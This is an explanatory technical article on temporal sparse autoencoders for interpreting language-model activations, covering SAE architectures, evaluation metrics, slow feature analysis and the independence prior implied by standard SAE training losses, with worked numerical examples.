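# Temporal sparse autoencoders for language models

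## What a sparse autoencoder does with one token's activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each word or piece of a word, the language model holds a long vector of numbers. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of the directions correspond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or text inside quotation marks. Researchers can change what the model writes by changing the weights in this sum.

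A standard SAE processes each of these vectors separately. Temporal sparse autoencoders, most of which date from late 2025 or after, are dictionary methods that also use the order of the text. "Temporal" here refers to position in the sequence. Other papers use the term for the steps of a training run, a series of saved checkpoints of one model, or the denoising steps of a diffusion model, which are separate subjects. In work on temporal methods, a "persistent" feature lasts from one point in the text to later ones, whereas *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a feature that stays in place across many layers of a model.

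### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most language models are transformers, which carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

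The activation x_t is the model's vector at one layer for token position t. In the residual stream, this vector has 768 entries for Pythia-160M and 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, two small open models that appear repeatedly in work on temporal sparse autoencoders.

A single entry of an activation, or neuron, seldom has one meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They proposed that this results from superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, so active features interfere with one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*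 (2023) states that features must be rare enough that this interference does not cancel the gain from representing more of them.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, the dictionary should be overcomplete, with more features than the activation has dimensions, and each activation should need only a few of them. An overcomplete dictionary can usually produce the same vector in infinitely many ways, and using only a few features narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the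 fact.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE with m features for activations of dimension d consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function σ between them:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation x_t into the code z_t, a list of m strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both maps to minimise

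$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(z_t)\Big)$$

over N tokens. The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight.

Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early versions use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. Training can also reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by making the strengths smaller and the decoder directions longer, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one.

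Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. TopK keeps the same number of strengths for every token, however much its activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n tokens, so k becomes the average per token. The resulting SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others, and it reconstructed activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B better than TopK did. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. JumpReLU, which *Gemma Scope* uses, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

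A small case shows the arithmetic. Take the three-dimensional activation x = (0.7, 0.8, 2.0) and a dictionary of five directions, each of length one:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder output | Strength after TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.22 | 0 |

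For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and all biases are zero, so each encoder output is the dot product of x with a feature's direction. For feature 4 this is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.06. TopK keeps features 3 and 4, and the decoder returns 2.00 × (0, 0, 1) + 1.06 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.636, 0.848, 2.0). The squared error is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064. If the dictionary had only the first three features, TopK would still keep two, features 2 and 3, and the squared error would be 0.7² = 0.49.

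With ReLU alone and these weights, features 1 to 4 would all be active, and the decoder would count the first two coordinates twice. A trained SAE learns encoder weights that differ from its decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues found that this difference reduces this kind of crosstalk between similar features.

### What sparsity does to general features

Suppose that the language model in the example really uses directions 1 and 2 as two separate features, and that both happen to be on. Feature 4 combines them. It describes neither accurately, but it takes up one place in the budget instead of two, so the loss favours it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition and describe two related faults. In feature splitting, a general feature such as "punctuation mark" breaks up into narrow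 ones for commas, periods and question marks, and the general feature disappears from the dictionary. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but no longer fires on some of the cases it should cover. Their example is a feature for female words in a model trained on children's stories. In a larger dictionary, it stopped firing on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature fired instead.

Such a gap matters to anyone tracking a feature through a text, because the feature will switch off at "Lily" and back on at "she" even though the subject has not changed.

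Their remedy is to nest dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has one ordered list of features and a set of prefix lengths M, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors that the prefixes achieve on their own:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t)=\sum_{m_i\in M}\big\lVert x_t-\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:m_i)}\,z_t^{(1:m_i)}+b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here the superscript 1:m_i selects the first m_i features. The loss also includes a small auxiliary term to discourage features that never activate. The Gemma-2-2B autoencoder used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct every activation on their own. If the "Lily" feature comes later in the list, the shorter prefixes don't include it, and their loss rises when the general feature fails to fire on "Lily", so the general feature keeps firing there.

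The test for absorption used features for a token's first letter and counted how often such a feature failed to fire on a word starting with that letter while a word-specific feature fired instead. At an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) still reports susceptibility to absorption and argues that new architectures will not fix it without stronger training objectives.

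### How researchers score an SAE

L0, the average number of active features per token, measures sparsity. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) measures reconstruction error as the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the NMSE, so an NMSE of 0.28 is an FVE of 72%.

Neither number measures whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by assigning a direction to every possible activation, without capturing any structure. So they also replace the original activation with the reconstruction in the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Their largest SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance when the baseline is an activation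 set to zero, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The autointerp score measures how well an explanation of a feature's meaning predicts the feature's activations on new examples. A language model writes the explanation after reading examples on which the feature activates. Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 read 49 examples and then predict activations on 60 others. They ran the same test on a transformer with random weights as a control, and its features had the higher median score. Many of those features fired on a single token, which makes an explanation trivial to write and check. The score can therefore favor features tied to particular words over features that follow a topic across a page.

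Sparse probing tests whether a handful of features is enough to predict a label. The Matryoshka experiments used 35 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment, profession and programming language. For each task, the researchers averaged the codes over each text, chose the most relevant feature, and fitted a simple classifier to it. Steering tests a feature's causal effect by fixing it at a chosen strength while the model runs and observing the output. When Gao and colleagues forced a profanity feature to negative values, GPT-2 produced much less profanity. *SAEBench* (2025) collects several of these evaluations, including absorption, into one benchmark. Most of them score tokens one at a time or average over a text, which removes the order of the tokens. The smoothness score, which compares a feature across neighbouring tokens, came only with the temporal methods.

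### Shuffled tokens, and what a standard SAE can still learn from context

Shuffling removes the order of tokens from the training data before the first update. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million passages, took the activations of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that every batch drew on diverse texts. They also list using too many tokens per passage among the factors that affect how many features go dead, or stop activating. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in blocks of about a million activations. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would add little but did not test this systematically. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a buffer of 1,000,000 tokens, filled from different documents and shuffled to avoid unstable training.

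Without the shuffle, batches would be more repetitive, but the objective would still ignore token order, because the loss is a sum of terms that each contain one activation and its own code. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives that this loss corresponds statistically to codes drawn independently for each token.

A standard SAE can find features that depend on context as well as features of isolated words. Attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into x_t, a point that *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) makes about later layers in particular, and the encoder can use whatever x_t contains. Gao and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active on text within quotation marks, most of all inside two nested pairs. They found another for a token that breaks a repeating pattern. Bricken and colleagues found separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

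A standard SAE cannot use the relation between the codes at different positions. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) note in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that the model's hidden states integrate the preceding context, while the SAE encodes each token independently. If the quotation feature is on for the first four tokens of a ten-token quoted sentence, off for the fifth and on again for the rest, the gap affects the loss only through the reconstruction error and the sparsity of the code at the fifth token. If another set of k features reconstructs that token slightly better, the loss is lower with the gap. When x_t leaves it unclear whether the quotation is still open, the encoder also cannot use the fact that the feature was on at the previous token.

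The budget of k = 20 also favors features that fuse a word with its context. A "physics" feature that stays on through a whole passage takes one of the twenty places at every token. A fused feature for "the in physics" takes one place where separate features for "the" and "physics" would take two. Bricken and colleagues thought their sparsity penalty might have produced fused features for this reason. But they believed that the language model itself also uses the combination to some extent, because a direction for "the in physics" allows sharper predictions of the next word than the sum of two separate directions. A dictionary full of word-specific features could therefore mean that the SAE missed a lasting "physics" feature, or that the model partly represents the context word by word.

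## Time as a learning signal, from slow feature analysis to early criticism of per-token dictionaries (1991 to mid-2025)

### Slowness in models of vision

The idea of learning a representation from the order of its inputs comes from research on vision. A small eye movement can change the light reaching a receptor in the retina, although the object in view stays the same. In *Slow Feature Analysis*, Wiskott (2003) argues that a useful internal representation should change about as slowly as the objects around us, because these usually change over several seconds while receptor responses change faster. He traces an early description of the principle to Geoffrey Hinton in 1989.

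Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a learning rule that uses this principle. He trained a network on sequences of patterns that shifted across a simulated retina, and it learned to generalise across the shifts. He suggested that complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a pattern at a range of positions, may develop in a similar way.

Researchers call this kind of rule a trace rule because it uses a trace, or running average, of a neuron's recent activity. A simple version is

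$$\bar{y}_t=(1-\eta)\,y_t+\eta\,\bar{y}_{t-1},\qquad \Delta w=\alpha\,\bar{y}_t\,x_t$$

where x_t is the input, y_t the neuron's response, ȳ_t the trace and w the neuron's input weights. The constant η sets how long the trace lasts, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a bar on the left makes the neuron respond with strength 1, and the bar then moves to the right, where the neuron does not yet respond. With η = 0.5 and no earlier activity, the trace is 0.5 at the first step and 0.25 at the second. The weights from the right-hand position therefore grow, although the neuron is silent. Without the trace they would not change. Rolls and Stringer (2001), in *Invariant object recognition in the visual system*, explain that recent activity is likely to concern the same object because sensory input is continuous in space and time. By the same mechanism, the rule would link two unrelated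 objects if one suddenly replaced the other.

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in an earlier paper also titled *Slow feature analysis*, turned slowness into an optimisation problem. Slow feature analysis (SFA) takes a changing input x(t) and looks for functions g_j whose outputs y_j(t) = g_j(x(t)) change as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \Delta(y_j)=\langle \dot{y}_j^{\,2}\rangle$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \langle y_j\rangle=0,\qquad \langle y_j^2\rangle=1,\qquad \langle y_k\,y_j\rangle=0\ \text{ for all } k<j$$

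The angle brackets denote averages over time, and ẏ is the rate of change of y. For a sequence of tokens, this would be the difference in y between one position and the next.

Without constraints, the best output would be a constant, which is perfectly slow but carries no information. Shrinking an output would also lower its Δ without changing the information it carries, since an output one tenth the size has a Δ one hundredth as large. Requiring zero mean and unit variance rules out both. The third constraint, decorrelation, prevents the second output from being a copy of the first and orders the outputs from slowest to fastest.

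Each SFA output depends only on the input at the same moment, so SFA cannot produce a slow output by averaging over the past. It has to find a quantity that is present in every input and changes slowly. *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, an introductory web page, illustrates this with a point that moves quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola itself moves slowly up and down. If the parabola is x₂ = x₁² + s, where s is its vertical position, both coordinates of the point change quickly, but x₂ − x₁² recovers s exactly at every moment.

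The algorithm finds such combinations in three steps. It first expands the input, here into the five terms x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². It then shifts and rescales the expanded signal so that every direction has zero mean and unit variance and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Finally, it picks the directions in which the signal changes least, which are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of a matrix built from the rates of change. These directions give the best solution within the chosen family of functions.

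Wiskott and Sejnowski trained one network design on different stimuli in a simple model of the visual system. Depending on the stimulus, the network learned to ignore an object's position, size, rotation or contrast and, to a lesser degree, its illumination. Training on a few one-dimensional objects was enough for it to generalise to new ones. Performance fell when the network had to learn to ignore several of these properties at once.

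Slowness does not guarantee that an output is useful. Wiskott also showed that the optimal outputs would be sine and cosine waves if the input did not restrict them. If the sequence runs from time 0 to π and its ends are free, the slowest permitted output is √2 cos t, which completes half an oscillation over the sequence and depends only on how much time has passed. A feature that tracked position in a document could likewise be very slow but carry no information about the subject.

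### Smoothness, non-stationarity and sparse transitions

Later work on representation learning made other assumptions about time. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trace their method, the T-SAE, to three of these approaches. Contrastive predictive coding (van den Oord and colleagues, 2018) assumes smoothness, meaning that nearby moments resemble one another. Time-contrastive learning (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) assumes non-stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the data change over time. Klindt and colleagues (2020) assume sparse transitions, in which only a few of the underlying factors change from one moment to the next.

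A contrastive objective trains a network to distinguish true pairs, such as two neighbouring moments, from mismatched ones. A network that gives every input the same output cannot do better than chance. With one true neighbour among four candidates, for example, it would assign each a probability of one quarter. The mismatched pairs therefore rule out the constant solution, as the variance constraint does in SFA. The T-SAE loss includes mismatched pairs for the same reason.

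Non-stationarity and sparse transitions are used for a different purpose, disentanglement, which means recovering the separate factors behind the data instead of mixtures of them. This is difficult because mixtures can fit the data as well as the true factors. Suppose two independent factors a and b have variances of 4 and 1 in the first half of a recording and 1 and 4 in the second half. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 have a covariance of 1.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second. These cancel over the whole recording, so the mixtures are uncorrelated overall, just like the true factors. Comparing the two halves can distinguish them, because only the true factors are uncorrelated in both.

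Sparse transitions can resolve the same ambiguity. If a changes by 1 while b stays the same, both mixtures change by about 0.71. The true factors are then the description in which the fewest values change at each step. Researchers call factors identifiable when the data determine them, apart from trivial differences such as order or scale.

The choice between slowness and sparse transitions matters for text because many features of text change abruptly. A quotation ends at a particular token, and a document can switch from physics to cooking between two sentences. SFA squares the rate of change, so it penalizes a single jump of size 1 ten times as much as a gradual rise in ten steps of 0.1. Requiring sparse transitions instead allows a feature to change suddenly as long as most others stay the same.

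### A topic model joined to a model of syntax

Language research also had a precedent for separating what lasts in a text from what changes at every word. In *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (2004), Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues observed that syntax mostly links words within a sentence, while sentences in the same document tend to share a subject and vocabulary. They combined two existing models, one suited to each pattern. A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns each word to an unobserved class, which sets the probabilities for the next word's class. A topic model treats a document as a mixture of topics, each with its own word probabilities, and ignores word order.

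Their combined model generates a document as follows:

1. Draw the document's mixture of topics.
2. For each word, draw a topic from this mixture, and draw a class using the transition probabilities from the previous word's class.
3. If the class is the one reserved for content words, draw the word from the topic. Otherwise, draw it from the class.

The HMM determines when a content word appears, and the topic model determines which one. Griffiths and colleagues chose this arrangement because every word depends on syntax, but only content words depend on the document's subject.

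They fitted the model with 200 topics and 20 classes to the 1.1-million-word Brown corpus, and to Brown combined with a much larger collection of educational texts. A topic model on its own filled its topics with "the", "of" and commas. The combined model produced topics such as "blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs" and put prepositions, pronouns and past-tense verbs into separate classes. It also fit both collections better than either component alone. They gave the model no information about grammar or meaning, so the differences in range were enough to separate the two roughly.

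On a collection of 1,713 machine-learning papers, however, the model treated "model", "algorithm" and "network" as syntax, because the papers used these words consistently whatever their subject. The division therefore depends on what varies between documents in the collection and need not match a linguist's division between syntax and meaning.

Bhalla and colleagues cite this work as a motivation for the T-SAE but use only part of its structure. In the 2004 model, the HMM's transition probabilities model syntax, and the mixture of topics stays fixed for the whole document. The T-SAE encourages its semantic features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens and places no temporal constraint on its other features, so it has no counterpart to the HMM's transitions.

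### Spurious localization

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models initially did not use time as a learning signal. By 2024, people had informally criticized them for ignoring an obvious regularity in their data. A feature for "the middle of a long English passage" will not be replaced at the next token by one for "the middle of a long Chinese passage". Yet a standard SAE incurs the sparsity penalty for encoding the language again at every token.

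According to the critique, per-token dictionaries should show "spurious localization", in which a feature that describes a whole passage switches on and off within it for no apparent reason. An L1 penalty can cause this. Suppose that the feature's direction has length one, no other active feature overlaps with it, and the activation's component along it is a. The best strength s minimises (a − s)² + λs, so it is a − λ/2 if a is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. If λ = 2 and the components along a feature for English are 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 at four successive tokens, the strengths are 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0. The feature is therefore off at the second and fourth tokens, even though the whole passage is in English. With TopK, the same gaps can appear when the current word activates stronger features that push the English feature out of the top k.

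Spurious localization would also make the usual descriptions of features misleading. If a feature's strongest activations all come from texts about AI agency, a researcher may label it "AI agency". But if the feature fires at only a few positions in those texts, for no known reason, the label describes the texts without explaining why the feature fires at those positions.

The proposed remedy was an SAE that uses attention over earlier tokens and encodes only what has changed. For 100 tokens of English followed by 100 of Cantonese, a per-token code needs an active language feature at all 200 positions. A code for changes could use just three events, with English turning on at the start, then English turning off and Cantonese turning on at the switch. The decoder would carry the current language forward, leaving the rest of the sparsity budget for new information. However, the code at a single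 position would be incomplete by itself, because a reader would have to find the most recent switch to know the language at token 150.

This extra power could also defeat the purpose of an SAE, according to the same critique. An autoencoder that reads across positions might chain calculations from one token to the next and become as opaque as the language model. Researchers would then face the original problem of interpreting attention, on a smaller scale.

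According to the critique, a single activation is the right unit of analysis only if one ignores attention. Before the last attention layer, the same vector can mean different things in two texts, because the model can still use other positions to settle the meaning. This applies even though the model's components read each activation directly, which a defender of per-token codes could cite as a reason to analyze activations one at a time.

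The critique included no experiment and no worked-out architecture, and gaps in a feature's activity can have other causes, such as feature absorption. *Tokenized SAEs* finds that features that mostly track simple properties of the input are common in one widely used family of SAEs, and attributes them instead to a large imbalance in the training data and a lack of complex error signals. It adds a separate bias for each token in the vocabulary, which reconstructs the part of the activation that depends on that token alone and frees the features to represent the rest. This method does not use word order, so an excess of word-level features is not in itself evidence that an SAE needs information from neighbouring tokens.

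Researchers later built methods that use information from multiple token positions. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, which predict a layer's output from the residual stream over a full context. *Priors in Time* is closer to the proposal. It uses attention over earlier tokens to model the predictable part of an activation and a sparse code for the remainder.

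### A temporal objective for SAEs

In mid-2025, *Leveraging the Sequential Nature of Language for Interpretability*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposed using the order of text to train SAEs. It argued that SAEs discard information specific to language, and that the sequence can serve as a self-supervised signal (one that needs no human labels) for separating semantic from syntactic features. It derived a training method from a model of how these features generate text, and called the resulting SAEs Temporal SAEs. It reported that Temporal SAEs capture semantic features better, with minimal loss in performance.

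Others also tried to train SAEs with temporal information that year. Bhalla and colleagues, who published the T-SAE later in 2025, name two of these attempts as the closest to their own work. Menon and colleagues used the temporal signal as weak supervision to learn more causal features, and Li and Ren used it to counter feature absorption. The T-SAE keeps the restriction that SFA placed on its functions. Neighbouring tokens affect what the encoder learns, but the trained encoder computes each code from a single activation.

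## The independence assumption in the standard training loss (November 2025)

In *Priors in Time*, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Can Rager and colleagues turned the informal criticism of per-token dictionaries into a mathematical claim. They interpreted SAE training as a form of statistical inference. Under this interpretation, a standard SAE assumes that the codes at different tokens are independent and come from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.).

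### From the loss to a prior

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation chooses the hidden quantities that are most probable given the data. Here the data are the activations x_1, …, x_T of a text with T tokens, and the hidden quantities are the codes z_1, …, z_T. Bayes' rule relates them:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)\;\propto\;P(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid z_1,\dots,z_T)\;P(z_1,\dots,z_T)$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the codes account for the activations. The second factor, the prior, is the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the activations.

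Suppose that each activation is the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in every coordinate and no dependence between tokens. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is then the reconstruction error, apart from a scale factor and a constant:

$$-\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid z_1,\dots,z_T)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2+\text{const}$$

Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising its negative logarithm. Multiplied by 2σ², this becomes

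$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert_2^2\;-\;2\sigma^2\log P(z_1,\dots,z_T)+\text{const}$$

The SAE loss has the same first term, and its second term is λ times the sum of the sparsity penalties S(z_t). (The loss also divides by the number of tokens, which does not move the minimum.) The two expressions agree if

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S(z_t)\Big)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\,S(z_t)\Big)$$

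The last step holds because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The codes are therefore independent, because the prior has one factor per token, and identically distributed, because every factor has the same form. This is Proposition 4.1 of the paper.

For example, a feature's strengths at four successive tokens might be 1, 1, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0. The L1 penalty is 2 for both patterns, so the prior gives them the same probability. If the loss also included the squared change between neighbouring tokens, the first pattern would add 1 and the second would add 3. The prior would then no longer split into one factor per token, and the steadier pattern would be more probable.

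TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty term. Lubana and colleagues rewrite their limits on the number of active features as penalties, using Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to move a constraint into the quantity being minimised. They arrive at the following priors:

| SAE | What enforces sparsity | Prior for the code at one token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 penalty | Every strength has the same Laplace distribution, independently |
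| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of active features | The number of active features has a fixed distribution, and all sets of that size are equally likely |
| TopK | Exactly k active features | All sets of k features are equally likely |
| BatchTopK | k active features on average | As for JumpReLU, with a mean of k |

BatchTopK fits the claim only approximately. The derivation treats the whole text as one batch with a fixed total number of active features, so an extra feature at one token leaves one fewer for the others. This makes the tokens' feature counts dependent, but only very weakly. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, the correlation between the counts at any two tokens, neighbouring or not, would be about −0.0002.

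Taken literally, these priors describe text badly. For a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and k = 20, the prior implies that two neighbouring tokens share 20 × 20 / 16,384 ≈ 0.02 active features on average. Under this prior, a "physics" feature would almost never stay active for fifty tokens in a row, even in a passage about physics.

### The number of active features at each position

Lubana and colleagues draw a corollary about sparsity. If the codes are i.i.d., then so is any quantity computed from each of them separately, including the number of active features, written ‖z_t‖₀:

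$$P(\lVert z_1\rVert_0,\dots,\lVert z_T\rVert_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\lVert z_t\rVert_0)$$

The distribution on the right is the same at every position. The prior therefore does not account for the possibility that the five-hundredth token of a document needs more features than the fifth, even though the model has processed much more text by then.

The corollary assumes both independence and stationarity, which can fail separately. In a stationary process, the statistics are the same at every position, but neighbouring tokens can still depend strongly on each other. Lubana and colleagues report evidence that neighbouring activations resemble each other, which would contradict independence but not stationarity. They also report evidence that activations carry more information later in a text, which would contradict stationarity.

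For ReLU SAEs, the corollary has little content if one takes the prior literally. A Laplace distribution is continuous, so the probability that a strength is exactly zero is zero, and every feature in the dictionary would be active at every token. The zeros in a trained ReLU SAE come from the optimisation, which sets a strength to zero when the evidence for it is too weak to outweigh the penalty. The L1 prior therefore describes a ReLU SAE's codes poorly, even at a single token.

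### Two features that are active equally often

An example shows what information the loss leaves out. Two features are each active on 10% of tokens. The first switches on at random, with probability 0.1 at every token. The second is a Markov chain, so its next state depends only on its current one. Once on, it stays on at the next token with probability 0.98.

The chance p that the second feature switches on follows from its frequency. In the long run, it must switch on as often as it switches off, so 0.9 × p = 0.1 × 0.02, which gives p ≈ 0.0022. The two features then behave very differently in a text of 1,000 tokens:

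| | Random feature | Persistent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active tokens, on average | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of staying on | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Probability of switching on | 0.10 | 0.0022 |
| Average length of an active stretch | 1.1 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Switches on or off, on average | 180 | 4 |
| Information in the on/off pattern | 0.47 bits per token | 0.035 bits per token |

The last row gives the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record whether the feature is on. For an event with probability p, this number is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The random feature needs H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits at every token. For the persistent feature, the cost depends on the previous state:

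$$0.1\times H(0.02)+0.9\times H(0.0022)\approx 0.1\times 0.141+0.9\times 0.023\approx 0.035$$

Recording the pattern over 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 469 bits for the random feature and 35 for the persistent one. A code that did not use the previous token would need 469 bits for each.

If the tokens are shuffled, the random feature and the persistent feature look the same, since each is on at one token in ten. The SAE loss ignores token order, so it doesn't distinguish them in ordered text either. Its expected value depends only on how often each kind of activation occurs. If the two features contribute to activations in the same way, any given SAE has the same expected loss on both.

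Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove the corresponding result for image models, which hold one activation for each small patch of an image. If P is any reordering of the patches, H the matrix of activations, Z the matrix of codes and D the dictionary, then

$$\mathcal{L}(PZ,\,D;\,PH)=\mathcal{L}(Z,\,D;\,H)$$

The loss is therefore the same whether the activations are in their original order or scrambled, as long as each code moves with its activation. This follows from the form of the loss alone and doesn't require a Bayesian interpretation.

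The missing information would matter most where an activation is ambiguous. Suppose the activation at the current token is three times as likely if the feature is off as if it is on. With a prior probability of 0.1, the odds that the feature is on are (0.1/0.9) × (1/3) = 1/27, or a probability of about 4%. If the feature was on at the previous token and has a 0.98 probability of staying on, the same activation gives odds of (0.98/0.02) × (1/3) ≈ 16, or a probability of about 94%.

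### Small budgets and curved data

Proposition 4.2 of *Priors in Time* assumes that the activations lie on a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface of any dimension. The local dimension m(x) is the number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface from x. According to the proposition, if the sparsity budget K is no larger than m(x) and the SAE reconstructs well, some points near x have different sets of active features. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

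Their proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the same K features are active at every point near x.
2. The decoder adds up multiples of K fixed directions, so all its outputs in this region lie in a flat space with at most K dimensions.
3. The data in the region vary in m(x) dimensions, which is more than K.
4. The decoder therefore misses some of the variation, and the reconstruction error is high, which contradicts the assumption of good reconstruction.

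The third step requires K to be smaller than m(x), and the proof in the appendix covers only this case. The main text also includes K = m(x), where the claim can fail. For example, if the data fill part of a plane, the same two features can be active at every point and reconstruct the data exactly.

How close the differing points must be depends on the allowed error. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a flat disc of radius R and only one feature can be active at a time. The best fixed direction captures the variation along one axis of the disc and misses the perpendicular variation, leaving a mean squared error of R²/4. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, one feature can cover a disc of radius 0.2, and the active feature has to change only over larger distances.

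Lubana and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a short dialogue in which Bob describes his week, from Monday to Sunday and on to the next Monday. In their drawing, an SAE with too small a budget divides the resulting geometry into regions with separate features. The geometry has experimental support. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the activations for the days of the week as a cycle. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the language model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

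Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, and the SAE has one feature for each day and can activate only one at a time. Monday and Tuesday are 51° apart, and their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, with a similarity of −0.90. The codes for any two days have a similarity of zero, because the days share no active feature. A researcher who looked only at the codes could not tell which days are neighbours.

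This resembles feature splitting, which Lubana and colleagues suggest their result helps to explain. But splitting does not completely remove the circle from the SAE, as the decoder directions for Monday and Tuesday still have a similarity of 0.62. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry, so the issue is whether its features organise it usefully.

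The proof does not strictly cover the circle, because a circle's local dimension is one, which equals the budget in this example. The features still have to change because the circle curves through a two-dimensional plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a condition that fits this case better. If a feature occupies a multidimensional subspace and the reconstruction error must be low, splitting is unavoidable when fewer directions can be active together than the subspace has dimensions.

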